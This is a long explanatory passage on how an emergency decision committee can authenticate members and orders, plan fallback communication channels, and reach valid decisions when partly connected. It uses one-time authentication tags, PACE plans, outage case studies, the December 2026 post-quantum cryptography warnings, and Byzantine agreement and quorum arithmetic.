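The checks so far establish who is present, but someone could still alter an order on its way. A message authentication code is a short tag that the sender calculates from the message and a shared secret key. The recipient repeats the calculation with the same key and compares the result with the tag. This protects against forged orders better than a digital fingerprint, which anyone can calculate without a key.

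Computers normally use standard methods with long tags. A simpler version needs only a pocket calculator. Suppose that the secretariat and a grid operator hold identical printed sheets, with two random numbers, *a* and *b*, on each line. Each number lies between 0 and 9,972. The sender writes the order as a number *m* and calculates the tag

*t* = (*a* × *m* + *b*) mod 9,973

Let *a* be 4,217 and *b* be 1,386, and let the order be 1403, meaning action 14 at site 03. The tag is (*a* × 1403 + *b*) mod 9,973, which is 3,848. Here "mod 9,973" means the remainder after dividing by 9,973, a prime number. If someone changes the site to 04, the correct tag becomes 8,065, and the operator will see that 3,848 is wrong.

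An attacker who intercepts the order and its tag still can't narrow down *a*, because each of its 9,973 possible values fits with some value of *b*. A forged tag for a different order therefore has a one in 9,973 chance of being right, whatever the attacker's skill or computing power. Using the same line for a second order would give the attacker two equations, enough to work out both secret numbers, so staff must cross out each line after one use. The operator must also limit the number of wrong tags a sender can try, as with a four-digit code.

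A correct authentication tag does not show that a message is new. Someone who recorded Monday's genuine order to disconnect a site could send it again on Thursday. On a paper code list, crossing out each line after use prevents this. Computers put a serial number and a time into the message before calculating the tag, and they reject any number they have already received. The message should also name its recipient, or an attacker could redirect it to another operator who holds the same key.

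### Theft, duress and replacement

A thief with a stolen card can answer every challenge correctly. Also requiring a memorised number helps, because a thief with three tries at a four-digit number has only a 0.03% chance of getting in. Members must report a loss quickly, which they are more likely to do if nobody punishes them for losing a card. The secretariat needs a printed list of cancelled cards in case it cannot reach its records.

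A member can be forced to read out a correct code, so members also need a duress word. This is a harmless-sounding phrase, or a second set of valid-looking answers, that secretly means "I am not free to speak". The official who hears it has to carry on normally while a colleague alerts the police, since any visible reaction could endanger the member. The body then gives no weight to what the member says. Members rarely use a duress word and easily forget it, so they need to practise it.

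Replacing stolen secrets during an emergency is slow if a courier has to visit every member. The secretariat can instead issue two sealed sets in advance and tell members to switch to the second if someone steals the first. It can send that instruction over an untrusted channel, because an attacker who holds the first set gains no access by faking it. A fake instruction would, however, use up the spare set.

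### Shared keys and public keys

Everything on a printed card is a shared secret, so both sides must have it in advance. If every pair of members needs its own secret, the number grows quickly with the size of the group, and 20 members need 190 (20 × 19 ÷ 2). If members share secrets only with the secretariat, 20 are enough, but a thief who stole the secretariat's copies could pose as anyone in the group. A shared secret also cannot prove which of its two holders wrote an order, because either could have produced the code that authenticates it.

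Public-key methods give each member two linked keys, a private one to keep secret and a public one to publish. The member uses the private key to sign messages digitally, and anyone can check the signature with the public key, so 20 members need only 20 pairs of keys. Two people who have never met can also use public-key methods to agree on a secret over an open line, as web browsers do when they open a secure connection.

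Anyone who could quickly solve a certain mathematical problem, such as splitting a very large number into its prime factors, could work out the private key from the public one. Nobody has found a fast way to do this on an ordinary computer or proved that none exists. The NSA (2022) warned that a powerful enough quantum computer could break the public-key systems then in use.

The US standards agency NIST has approved post-quantum methods, which run on ordinary computers and should resist attacks by quantum computers. Two of the most important are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

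### The warnings of December 2026

On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a theoretical attack, found with unreleased models, on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack would need a quantum computer. According to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Anthropic said that the attack posed no practical threat but that the company was somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run. An independent panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, judged that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards. It urged organisations to keep moving to the standards and to use their highest security settings, iTnews reports in *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*.

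Two days later the NSA issued a broader warning. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", and that these, together with quantum computing, posed a significant threat. It told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. These systems include military command and control, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

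On the same day the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, said jointly that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam says that the two statements answer different questions, which is a better explanation than the article's suggestion that the agencies could not agree. Most encryption is safe today, but adversaries are storing intercepted messages in the hope of reading them later, so information that must stay secret for many years is already at risk.

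The public does not know what the companies found. The joint statement does not name the affected systems (The Paypers, *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, 2026), and the agencies have not named the companies. Matishak and Martin (*Feds*, 2026) were unsure whether the warning referred to Anthropic's research. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times (*NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*).

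The NSA's guidance offers only weak clues. The agency tells operators to find and remove several widely used methods, but it does not call them broken, and none is currently approved for national security systems. It keeps the lattice standards and allows larger versions of some older methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and the matter was "a big deal", according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Cloudflare sells security services, but it signed a public statement supporting the guidance alongside Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and others that would have to pay for the change.

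Secrecy is reasonable until the weakness is fixed, but it means an emergency body cannot judge its exposure. A civilian secretariat should ask its national cyber security agency whether the discovery affects its meeting software, log-in system and devices. The answer may be classified, so someone in the secretariat needs security clearance to receive it.

Stored recordings threaten the secrecy of old discussions, which is the danger Povolny describes, but impersonating a member requires a method that works at the time of the meeting. An adversary who breaks a signature method in 2030 cannot then join a meeting held in 2026. However, some public keys last for many years because manufacturers build them into equipment to check software updates. An attacker who could forge an update might take over the members' devices without imitating anyone.

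The change will also take years. Matishak and Martin report that an executive order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2031 to switch the digital signatures on their most important systems to newer methods, though Otto gives 2030 for the whole transition. Until then, many officials will prove their identity with older methods. Otto reports that the NSA's advisory stressed the ability to replace a method as much as the method's strength. A body buying new equipment can ask suppliers how long it would take to replace a method and whether the equipment would keep working during the change.

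### Codes delivered by hand

A single mathematical discovery could make many security systems fail at once, because hardware keys, secure websites, encrypted calls and software updates all depend on public-key methods, and many use the same ones. Most current hardware keys sign with 256-bit elliptic curves, which experts in the Wall Street Journal report listed among the methods a quantum computer might break within a few years.

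Shared-key methods are a sensible reserve because they do not require publishing anything linked to the secret. The NSA's current list of approved methods keeps AES-256, a shared-key cipher, and the SHA-384 and SHA-512 fingerprint methods, according to UA.News in *National Security Agency outlines six steps for transition to post-quantum cryptography*. Even these could in principle have undiscovered flaws, which the printed sheet of one-time numbers avoids as long as the numbers are random and nobody else sees them.

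How the secrets are delivered matters as much as the authentication method. If a secretariat emailed the sheets of secrets, they would be only as safe as the public-key encryption protecting the email, and an adversary who had stored the message might later break the encryption and read it. A courier who hands the sheet to the member avoids that problem and can check the member's identity in person.

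The burden comes from the number of people who need cards. If 20 members each have two deputies and the secretariat replaces every card four times a year, it has to make 240 deliveries a year. If each holder has a 1% chance of losing a card in any quarter, at least one of the 60 cards will be lost in about 45% of quarters. Couriers also have to reach members who are abroad, and someone has to print the sheets on a machine that keeps no copy.

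A secretariat can limit the work by giving sheets only to regular members, their deputies and the few operators who would receive its most dangerous orders. It can rely on hardware keys and call-backs for everyone else. It can also keep spare sheets in a safe for people who join during the emergency and can collect one in person.

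## Which channels take over when the usual ones fail, and who calls the switch?

A code card or hardware key is useful only while members can reach one another. A committee therefore has to agree in advance which channel will replace one that fails and how members will learn of the switch. The usual tool is the PACE plan described earlier.

CISA's *Set Your PACE* (2025) describes the plan's four levels. The primary channel is the best one, which people normally use. The alternate is another common method that works less well. The contingency may be slower and less convenient but still works, and the emergency channel is a last resort that may delay operations. Domestic Preparedness, a trade publication for emergency managers, also says the contingency should use "totally different technology".

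CISA's *Leveraging the PACE Plan into the Emergency Communications Ecosystem* (2023), a guide that draws on a US Army manual, sets five tests for a plan:

- Feasible: both ends have enough working equipment and trained people.
- Acceptable: setting up a fallback does not disrupt other emergency work.
- Suitable: each channel can carry what the group needs to send.
- Distinguishable: no channel relies on whatever has just failed.
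- Complete: the plan covers every channel and the trigger for each move.

Planners can easily misjudge whether channels are separate. CISA gives the example of a plan that lists email, Facebook and texting as three levels. If all three depend on one phone and its mobile data, the plan has only one channel.

### A plan for nine people

The plan below is invented. It is for a nine-member committee with a secretariat in the capital.

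| Level | Channel | Supplier | Power | Capacity | Identity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Video meeting and email | Office software company, over the department's internet provider | Mains, with a building generator | All nine at once, with full documents | Hardware key at log-in, then a roll call |
| Alternate | Conference call on separate mobile phones | A mobile operator that shares no network with the internet provider | Phone batteries, and backup power at the masts | All nine at once, voice only | Secretariat rings each member from a printed list and asks for a single-use code word |
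| Contingency | Satellite phones | Satellite company | Handset batteries, spares and car chargers | One member at a time, by voice or short text | Challenge and response from a printed card |
| Emergency, distant members | High-frequency radio at staffed government sites | The government's own stations | Generators with a week's fuel on site | One speaker at a time, short messages | Tag from a sheet of one-time numbers |
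| Emergency, nearby members | Courier, then a meeting at a fixed place | The secretariat's own staff | Vehicle fuel | Full documents, delivered within hours | Courier whom the member knows, or an official pass |

The supplier column should name the company whose equipment carries the traffic, which may not be the company that bills for the service. The alternate channel should not be the email supplier's video service, since email and video failed together in the Microsoft outage described earlier.

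Separate generators may also depend on the same road for fuel. *Building PACE Capabilities for the Current Threat Environment* (Sledjeski and Bristow, 2025), a paper for the US research organisation MITRE, reports that about 74% of mobile phone sites in western North Carolina stopped working during Hurricane Helene in 2024. The state's backup radio network also had trouble, because debris kept crews from refuelling all the generators at its towers.

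Capacity falls steeply from one level to the next. If members can write down dictation at 25 words a minute, a 50-word order takes two minutes to dictate and two more to read back. On a conference call, one member can read it back while the others check their own copies, so all nine have it in four minutes. Satellite phones reach one member at a time, so the same order takes 36 minutes, and a 500-word order would take six hours.

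A telephone tree, in which the secretariat rings three members and each of them rings two more, would deliver the short order to everyone within 20 minutes. But members would then have to verify each other's identity, which they couldn't do with printed cards that each member shares only with the secretariat.

### Priority calling and its limits

Priority calling has its origin in the Cuban missile crisis. Poor communications among the United States, the Soviet Union, NATO and other governments had threatened to make the crisis worse, and Kennedy ordered a review. On 21 August 1963 he set up the National Communications System to link federal agencies' networks and make them more likely to survive an attack. Its office later created services that give officials priority on public networks:

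- The Government Emergency Telecommunications Service covers calls on the fixed network.
- The Wireless Priority Service covers mobile calls.
- Telecommunications Service Priority obliges companies to install and repair critical circuits first.

President Obama dissolved the office in 2012, and CISA now manages all three services. Critical organisations can enrol in the two calling services for free, according to a CISA message in The Gazette.

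Priority calling services help when a network is crowded, but not when it has failed. If 10,000 people try to call over a network with room for 1,000 conversations, a priority call can take the next free line. Sledjeski and Bristow still recommend the services but warn that they don't guarantee a connection, particularly in an attack on several providers at once.

### Satellites, radio, couriers and meetings

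Satellite phones bypass local masts, but their calls still pass through ground stations that need electricity, and most then travel over ordinary telephone networks. Some satellite systems also rely on commercial cloud computing. In a wide outage, many users would turn to satellites at once and could overwhelm them. Sledjeski and Bristow also point to the 2022 attack on the satellite company Viasat, in which malware wiped customers' modems. They accept satellites as a contingency channel but advise against relying on them at the emergency level.

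High-frequency radio can reach more than 3,000 miles without using any company's network. It needs a large antenna and a trained operator, and anyone can listen. In an American programme called SHARES, owners of high-frequency stations volunteer to pass on emergency messages in a common format. The programme at one point had more than 1,000 stations.

Radio is also slow. Sledjeski and Bristow give a range of 3 to 240 kilobits a second, while satellite links can reach 250 megabits or more. At 3 kilobits a second, a five-megabyte map would take about three hours and 40 minutes to send. A courier could carry it across a city in less time, along with the signed original of an order.

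Couriers need known routes, relay points and practice. One infrastructure operator told Sledjeski and Bristow that in an emergency "we would use runners", and they thought this feasible in a limited area with trained people but doubtful over long distances or many weeks. The nine-member committee is small enough for runners to work if its members are in one city, but a minister abroad depends on radio.

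Meeting in person needs no equipment, and colleagues who know each other can recognise an impostor. ExComm met at 10 a.m. every day, so its members didn't need to be summoned. But one fire, infection or attack could disable the whole committee, and members may spend hours travelling, during which nobody can reach them. Part of the committee could meet at a second site, with couriers or radio linking the two.

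### One fault behind several channels

If three channels each fail 5% of the time and their failures are independent, all three will be down together about once in 8,000 occasions (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125). But if a tenth of each channel's failures come from one cause that disables all three, that cause alone will take them all down on 0.5% of occasions, or one in 200.

In general, let *p* be the chance that a channel fails, *β* the share of its failures that come from the common cause, and *n* the number of channels. The chance that all of them fail is approximately

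*β* × *p* + ((1 − *β*) × *p*)^*n*

| Channels | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| Three independent channels | 1 in 8,000 |
| Three, with a tenth of failures from a shared cause | About 1 in 200 |
| Four, with a tenth of failures from a shared cause | About 1 in 200 |
| Three with a tenth from a shared cause, plus an unrelated channel that fails 20% of the time | About 1 in 1,000 |

Adding a fourth channel that is exposed to the same fault as the other three barely reduces the chance of losing all contact. A courier service that fails one time in five is far less reliable than the other channels, but adding it cuts that chance to a fifth if it fails independently of them. Reducing the share of failures that affect all channels at once from 10% to 5% helps about as much as halving every channel's failure rate.

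These odds assume an ordinary day. They would be worse in an emergency, because a storm or a surge of callers can disrupt several channels at once, and an attacker can choose which ones to disrupt.

### Facebook, 4 October 2021

During a 2021 outage, Facebook's engineers lost their out-of-band route into the network along with everything else. According to the account Facebook (2021) published the next day, someone doing routine maintenance issued a command to check the capacity of the backbone, the network that connects the company's data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone. An audit tool should have blocked it, but the tool had a bug.

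Smaller Facebook sites answered requests from the rest of the internet for the company's addresses. Engineers had set these sites to stop announcing their own locations if they lost contact with the data centres, since that normally meant a bad connection. When the backbone went down, the sites all stopped announcing their locations at once, and nobody outside could find Facebook. The loss of the address system also broke many of the internal tools that engineers would have used to investigate.

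Facebook does not explain why its out-of-band access also failed. It had to send engineers to the data centres, where strict security delayed them. Popular Science's *Facebook has an explanation for its massive Monday outage* reports that the card-key system had also stopped working. ThousandEyes' *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week* reports that the outage lasted almost six hours.

Facebook still considered strong everyday security worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. A crisis committee could avoid this tradeoff at its fallback meeting place. If the electronic locks there depend on the office network, a guard with a mechanical key and a printed list of members can let people in.

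### Rogers, 8 July 2022

During an outage at Rogers, a Canadian telephone and internet company, staff lost contact with one another and with their equipment. CRTC's *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which the consultancy Xona Partners wrote for Canada's telecommunications regulator, traces the outage to a network upgrade. Staff deleted a filter from some routers, and a flood of data then overwhelmed the routers at the core of the network, which began to fail within two minutes. Mobile and fixed-line services shared that core, so more than 12 million customers lost both. Services came back gradually over about 26 hours.

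Rogers had rated the upgrade as high risk, but its method lowered that rating after each successful phase. By the sixth phase, staff no longer had to test the change in a laboratory.

Rogers engineers normally repaired equipment through a management network, which ran over the core network that had failed. They also relied on Rogers phones and internet to talk to each other. About five hours into the outage, Rogers sent SIM cards from rival operators to its remote sites. Engineers needed about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because they could not read the routers' error logs at first.

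Federal, provincial and city governments were among the customers who lost services in the Rogers outage. A committee that used Rogers for its office internet and Fido for its spare phones would have lost both, because Fido is a Rogers brand. Sledjeski and Bristow describe the same risk between competing companies, since one company's circuit may run through another's equipment. They call the result "a false sense of varied communications".

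Organisations often depend on communications equipment that others control. *Public Safety Communications Dependencies on Non-Agency Infrastructure and Services* (SAFECOM and NCSWIC, 2020) cites a 2018 survey in which more than 35% of responding organisations said that failures of equipment outside their control had affected their ability to communicate. Owning the equipment only partly solves the problem. After Hurricane Florence in 2018, a local public-safety radio system in North Carolina was disrupted, and responders relied on a broadband network that had been their second choice.

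### When to move, and on whose word

During the Rogers outage, many customers' phones did not switch to a rival network even for emergency calls. The phones stayed connected to Rogers' radio masts, which were still transmitting although the core network had failed. People can also be misled by a good signal, which shows only that the nearest part of a system works. A better test is whether a colleague has answered a message.

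Scheduled contact times make that test routine. Suppose the secretariat contacts each member every half hour and one contact in 20 fails for a trivial reason, such as a member being in a lift. If one missed contact sent a member to the next channel, that member would switch needlessly two or three times a day. Waiting for two misses in a row reduces this to about once every nine days, and waiting for three to about twice a year. But a real failure may then go unnoticed for up to an hour with two misses, or an hour and a half with three.

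Even with the two-miss rule, nine members would together switch channels unnecessarily about once a day. When only one member loses the channel, that member should therefore switch without the others, and a secretariat official should follow. The whole committee switches only when several members have lost the channel at about the same time.

If the plan sets times for changing channels, nobody has to order a switch when one fails. Sledjeski and Bristow recommend such rules: someone who has heard nothing for a set number of hours carries out a listed action or sends a person to the control centre. For a committee, the rule could be a timetable. At the start of each hour, members try the primary channel, the alternate, the satellite phones and the radio in that order, for five minutes each. Each member stops once the secretariat has acknowledged them, and the secretariat continues until it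 has heard from all nine. Everyone with a working channel makes contact within 20 minutes, even if they never received notice of a switch.

A second office should follow the same timetable in case the secretariat loses its connections. CISA's 2023 guide also advises planning for a total loss of communications. A committee that never regains contact needs rules for devolving its authority.

Someone has to order the other moves. Any member, or the secretariat's duty officer, could be allowed to move the committee down a level. Returning to a higher level could require the chair's approval, on technical advice. An unnecessary move down wastes time, but an early return may put the committee back on a channel that an intruder is still reading.

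Several people in different buildings should have the authority to switch channels and warn others. Rogers took almost four hours to tell Canada's 911 network providers about its outage, and said this was because its operations centre had no connection. The assessment for the CRTC points out that Rogers could have assigned someone outside that centre to notify them. A US rule requires such warnings within 30 minutes of a company discovering the problem.

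### Dead channels and compromised ones

A compromised channel still works, but an intruder can read or alter what it carries. Members must not use it to announce a move to another channel, because the intruder could read the notice and follow them. The intruder could also split the committee by blocking the notice for some members, or send a second notice naming a different channel.

| | Dead channel | Compromised channel |
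|---|---|---|
| Typical sign | Two missed contact times | A forged message, an unknown account or a leak |
| Who starts the move | Each member, by the timetable | Any member or the duty officer |
| Where the notice goes | Every channel, including the dead one | Only a channel that shares no device, account or supplier with it |
| Next channel | The next level down | The first level that meets the same condition, even if the committee has to skip one |
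| Use of the old channel | Keep testing it | Harmless routine messages only |
| Return | After several successful contacts | After specialists have cleared it and members have new passwords and codes |

Sledjeski and Bristow advise planning for a quiet switch to other channels when intruders may be in the network. In the nine-member plan, a duty officer who suspected the email system was compromised would ring each member on the separate mobile phone, using the printed list, and carry out the identity check before explaining. The officer would not reply to the suspicious message or warn colleagues by email. If the officer suspected the members' mobile phones, they would go straight to satellite phones or couriers.

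Sudden silence would also alert the intruder, so members might keep sending routine messages on the old channel for a while. These messages have to be harmless, since a junior official who has not heard about the move may act on them. Officials should preserve the old messages for investigators.

Members also need protection from false orders to switch channels. In the Singapore case, the fraudsters moved their victim from WhatsApp to a Zoom meeting they controlled. A simple rule would have members switch only to a channel in their printed plan and refuse any new link or number that arrives with the order.

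People will sometimes declare a channel compromised when it isn't. Since members can carry on with the alternate, the committee loses only some convenience and perhaps an hour to a false alarm. That loss is small enough for members to report suspicions early, provided the alternate is good enough for a day's work.

### Keeping messages straight

On the lower-level channels, members cannot easily call back to ask a question. CISA's 2023 guide warns that unclear messages will then delay critical action, and advises using more formal messages and standard forms so that senders include everything the first time. A committee's form could have lines for the message number, time, sender, recipient, action, place, expiry time and tag. The sender fills in every line, writing "none" where nothing applies, so that a blank always means something is missing.

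If messages are numbered, a member who receives 11, 12 and 14 knows to ask for 13. Numbering also exposes crude forgeries, because two different messages numbered 14 cannot both be genuine. But members can't tell from the numbers alone that the latest message is missing, so at each scheduled contact the secretariat should state the number of the last message it sent, even when it has no news.

Read-back catches mistakes in hearing and writing. The recipient reads the message back from the written copy, and the sender corrects any errors. If listeners mishear one message in 50 and read-back catches nine errors in ten, one message in 500 stays wrong. Saying numbers digit by digit also helps, because "fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike on a bad line.

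Reading an order back over open radio also repeats it to anyone listening. Sledjeski and Bristow suggest that members share codebooks in advance, so that "action 14, site 03" means nothing to an outsider. A code hides the meaning but does not prove who sent the message, so the tag is still necessary.

### Spare channels that nobody uses

In 2026 CISA, with contributions from the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, told service providers to establish backup communication methods and test them regularly, for when primary systems are "degraded or compromised". The examples include radios, telephone trees, conference lines, separate email and out-of-band communications. The guidance also recommends scheduled meetings between teams and time-stamped updates, even when there is nothing new to report. It is written for companies that must communicate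 during an outage, so a crisis committee has to work out for itself which of these methods are independent of its primary systems.

Richard Horne, the head of Britain's NCSC, has told every organisation to plan for working without any IT, according to The Independent's *Prepare to work without IT at all, warns UK cyber chief*. To do that, the secretariat would need paper forms, printed contact lists and a way to copy documents by hand.

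Rarely used channels become unreliable unless they are checked. Suppose each of nine satellite phones has a 2% chance a month of becoming unusable because of a flat battery, a lapsed subscription or a loss. After a year without a check, about seven of the nine would work on average, and the chance that all nine did would be only 11%. Checking them every month and fixing any problems would keep that chance above 80%.

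Many emergency managers and utility staff at a MITRE exercise in 2024 were unsure whether their printed contact lists were complete or current, and some no longer kept paper copies. One useful practice from the exercise was to send every site an updated list each day to print. PNNL, a US national laboratory, advises writing the date of the last update beside each contact.

Officials who find the approved channel awkward may return to the apps on their own phones. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025) reports that when the COVID-19 pandemic sent staff home, some used unauthorised video apps and personal laptops and phones because parts of the US Defense Department were not ready for remote work. With limited exceptions, department policy did not allow staff to use such apps just because they were convenient or seemed secure. The inspectors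 reviewed seven earlier reports on similar problems and found that 22 of the 48 recommendations in them were still open.

The Pentagon's inspector general found that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth "did not comply" with policy when he sent sensitive operational information on Signal (McBrien, 2025, *Pentagon Inspector General Releases Report on Hegseth’s Signal Use*). The case shows that senior people also turn to familiar apps, but it doesn't show how spare channels decay, because the official systems had not failed. The pandemic is closer to what a crisis committee would face.

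Rules alone are a weak remedy for the use of outside apps. The DoD Office of Inspector General recommended that the department provide its own mobile tools that let staff share information with people outside the department. Officials agreed but rejected a proposal to cover the risks of outside apps in annual cyber training. They accepted tailored training for senior leaders, which may help more if the approved tool is as easy to use as the app it replaces.

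Regular use is the best protection against decay. Sledjeski and Bristow suggest weekly drills of a few minutes, such as ringing a partner on an emergency line. The secretariat's staff could run most of these drills, and members could hold one ordinary meeting a month on the alternate channel. A 15-minute monthly meeting of nine members takes a combined 27 hours a year.

In a real emergency, someone will use a consumer app, and sometimes it will be the only thing working. The assessment of the Rogers outage recommends that telephone companies consider such apps as an alternative in certain failures. A committee could allow them only for messages asking a member to make contact by the printed plan. These messages would contain no decisions or secrets, and a fake one would only cause the member to ring the real secretariat.

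## How can a partly connected group reach one valid decision?

A backup channel may restore contact with only some members of an emergency decision body, or leave two groups that can talk among themselves but not to each other. Each group must then work out whether it can still decide, and whether the other might be deciding something different. Computer networks have the same problem, and two results from computer science show limits on what any committee can achieve by exchanging messages.

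### Two sites and an unreliable link

In the two generals problem, two divisions of an army will defeat an enemy if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. Their generals can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, credit the puzzle to a 1978 work by Gray. They show that the generals can never be certain of attacking together, even when every message happens to get through.

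General A proposes an attack at dawn but will not attack without a reply, because the proposal may not have arrived. General B replies but cannot be sure that the reply arrived, so B wants an answer to it. A then wants an answer to that answer.

The proof supposes that some number of delivered messages is enough and takes the smallest such number. This number cannot be zero, because B would never have heard of the plan. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that both generals attack or neither does, the other general must attack even if the message is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest. Any correct procedure therefore "guarantees that neither general ever attacks" (*Common knowledge revisited*).

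If five committee members in the capital and four at a backup site want to disconnect both ends of a power line at the same moment, no number of read-backs over unreliable links will make each site certain that the other will act. They have to accept a small risk that only one will. The capital can send the order by five routes and act without waiting for a reply, while the backup site acts on any copy that arrives. If each route fails 20% of the time, independently of the others, all five fail about once in 3,000 attempts. A reply is still useful because the capital can then stop sending copies.

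Halpern and Moses trace the difficulty to a lack of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each message adds at most one level to this chain. People in the same room can reach common knowledge at once, because they hear an announcement and see the others hearing it. If a secretariat instead phones nine ministers separately with the same news, each minister knows it but can't be sure the others do. When the group is on one call, the chair should therefore announce even what everyone has already heard.

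Uncertain delays also prevent common knowledge, even when every message arrives. Sites can more easily agree to act within a set period, so an order that lets them act up to ten minutes apart is more practical than one that requires them to act at the same second.

### Members who tell different stories

A committee may also contain a false member, such as an impostor, a minister acting under threat or an honest minister whose laptop an intruder controls. A false member can tell different colleagues different things. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows how many members a group needs to withstand this. Withstanding it means that when one member sends an order to the others, all the honest recipients follow the same order, and if the sender is honest, they follow the one the sender gave.

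Three people cannot guarantee that they will reach one valid decision if one of them may be lying. Suppose the chair tells the health minister to close the airports, but the transport minister tells her that the chair ordered him to keep them open. She cannot tell whether the chair or the transport minister is lying, so she has to follow the chair, who may be honest. By the same reasoning, the transport minister has to follow whatever the chair told him. If the chair gave them different orders, one minister closes the airports and the other keeps them open.

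The limit extends to larger groups. If six people had a method that coped with two liars, three people could use it by playing two parts each. One liar among the three would control only two of the six parts, so the method would still work. But three people cannot cope with one liar, so no such method exists for six. In general, a group needs at least 3*m* + 1 members to cope with *m* liars. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal reasoning like the airport argument, and cite an earlier paper for the rigorous proof.

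Four people can still agree on an order if one of them lies. The chair gives the order, the three ministers tell one another what they heard, and each follows the majority of the three versions. If one minister lies, the two honest ministers still have two true versions out of three. If the chair lies, all three ministers are honest, so they end up with the same three versions and reach the same result. If there is no majority, they follow a default order agreed in advance.

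Nine members can therefore tolerate two false ones, but tolerating three would require a group of ten. Spreading one member's view takes three rounds and 400 separate messages (8, then 56, then 336), so spreading all nine views would take 3,600 unless members combined some messages. A meeting takes much less work, because everyone hears a speaker at once and a false member cannot tell different members different things. A conference call has the same advantage unless an intruder controls the line and plays different speech to different members.

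Unforgeable signatures remove the 3*m* + 1 limit. Each minister signs the order and passes it on, so nobody can misreport what the chair sent. If the chair signs two conflicting orders, every honest minister receives both and can see the deception. They then apply the same rule to both orders and reach the same decision.

This works only if everyone can check every signature. Digital signatures allow this, but tags from a printed sheet do not, because only the person holding the matching sheet can check them. A committee that has fallen back to radio and paper sheets should assume that the limit of two false members applies. It should also count dead lines towards the two, since members cannot tell a broken line from a false member when nobody can sign. With signatures, a broken line matters only if it leaves no honest route between members.

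Neither method can correct a false figure that a genuine minister passes on. It ensures only that everyone receives the same one.

Members also need to know when to stop waiting for a message. Lamport and colleagues assume that recipients can notice a missing message, which requires a maximum delivery time and clocks that roughly agree. If a report is due at noon, delivery takes at most ten minutes and clocks differ by at most two minutes, a member can treat the report as missing at 12:12. A report that passes through three signers could take until 12:36. If delays have no limit, no fixed procedure can guarantee that the group will reach a decision if even one member might fail.

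### How many must agree

If a decision needs the agreement of *q* of *n* members, any two decisions have at least 2*q* − *n* supporters in common. The table applies this to nine members. Its last column assumes each member can be reached 80% of the time, independently of the others.

| Members who must agree | Fewest supporters that two decisions share | Members the group can do without | Chance of reaching enough members |
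|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 98% |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 91% |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 74% |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 44% |

In a nine-member body, a quorum of five votes prevents two separated groups from making conflicting decisions, provided every member is honest. Two conflicting decisions would need ten votes, and nine honest members cast only nine. But a dishonest member who votes in both groups can supply the tenth, so both decisions could pass.

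With a quorum of six, two conflicting decisions would need 12 votes. The seven honest members would each vote for only one decision, so even if the two dishonest members voted for both, there would be at most 11 votes. A quorum of six also lets the group act if both dishonest members refuse to vote, because seven honest members remain.

A quorum of six makes deadlock more likely than a quorum of five. Any four members can then block a decision, so two false members need to persuade only two honest colleagues to join them. Five may be the better choice where members have met in person and know one another, while six suits a group that has to meet through channels it does not fully trust.

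### When the group splits

These quorums are counted against the full membership, including people nobody can reach. If a majority of those in contact were enough, three people in a group of five could issue one order and three in a group of four could issue the opposite one. Members at one site cannot tell from silence whether the others are meeting without them.

| How nine members split | Quorum of five | Quorum of six |
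|---|---|---|
| Five and four | The five can decide if they all agree | Neither side can decide |
| Four and four, with the ninth missing | Neither side can decide | Neither side can decide |
| Four and four, with a false ninth member in touch with both | Both sides can decide, and their orders may conflict | Neither side can decide |

If five members are on one side of a communications break and the quorum is five, any one of them can block a decision, including one acting in bad faith.

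If a nine-member group is split four and four and the ninth member is missing, finding that person is the most urgent task under a quorum of five, because the first side to do so may be able to decide. Under a quorum of six, the ninth member's vote is not enough for either side. An honest ninth member who can reach both sides is more useful as a relay, and can reconnect the group by carrying signed proposals and votes without being able to alter them.

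### Acting in both halves or in at most one

Before an emergency, the group has to choose whether both sites may act if they lose contact with each other, or at most one. If both may act, each can still protect people, but their orders may conflict. If at most one may act, their orders cannot conflict, but there may be nobody able to decide, for example when the members are split evenly. No procedure avoids both drawbacks, because members who cannot hear the other site do not know what it is ordering.

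The choice can vary with the kind of decision. Both sites could have the power to order hospitals to start their generators, since a duplicate order does no harm and an unnecessary one is easy to reverse. Shutting down the national grid or accusing another country of an attack should require the full quorum.

Two sites that lose contact can still distribute scarce supplies if the plan divides the stock between them in advance. If a country has 1,000 spare ventilators, the plan could let each site give out up to 500 without consulting the other. The total would stay within the stock, although one site might run out while the other still had some left. Decisions that are both urgent and irreversible are harder. The group might agree in advance to a lower quorum for one named action, but it should recognise that two sites could each reach that quorum.

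### Codes that need several holders

Recipients can enforce a quorum themselves if each order must carry approval codes from at least *k* of *n* members. For example, nine members might each hold a code, and a grid operator would accept an order only if it carried valid codes from any six. If the members were split between sites of five and four, neither site could produce six codes, so the operator would not have to know about the split. Missile squadrons use the same principle when they require votes from two of five launch crews.

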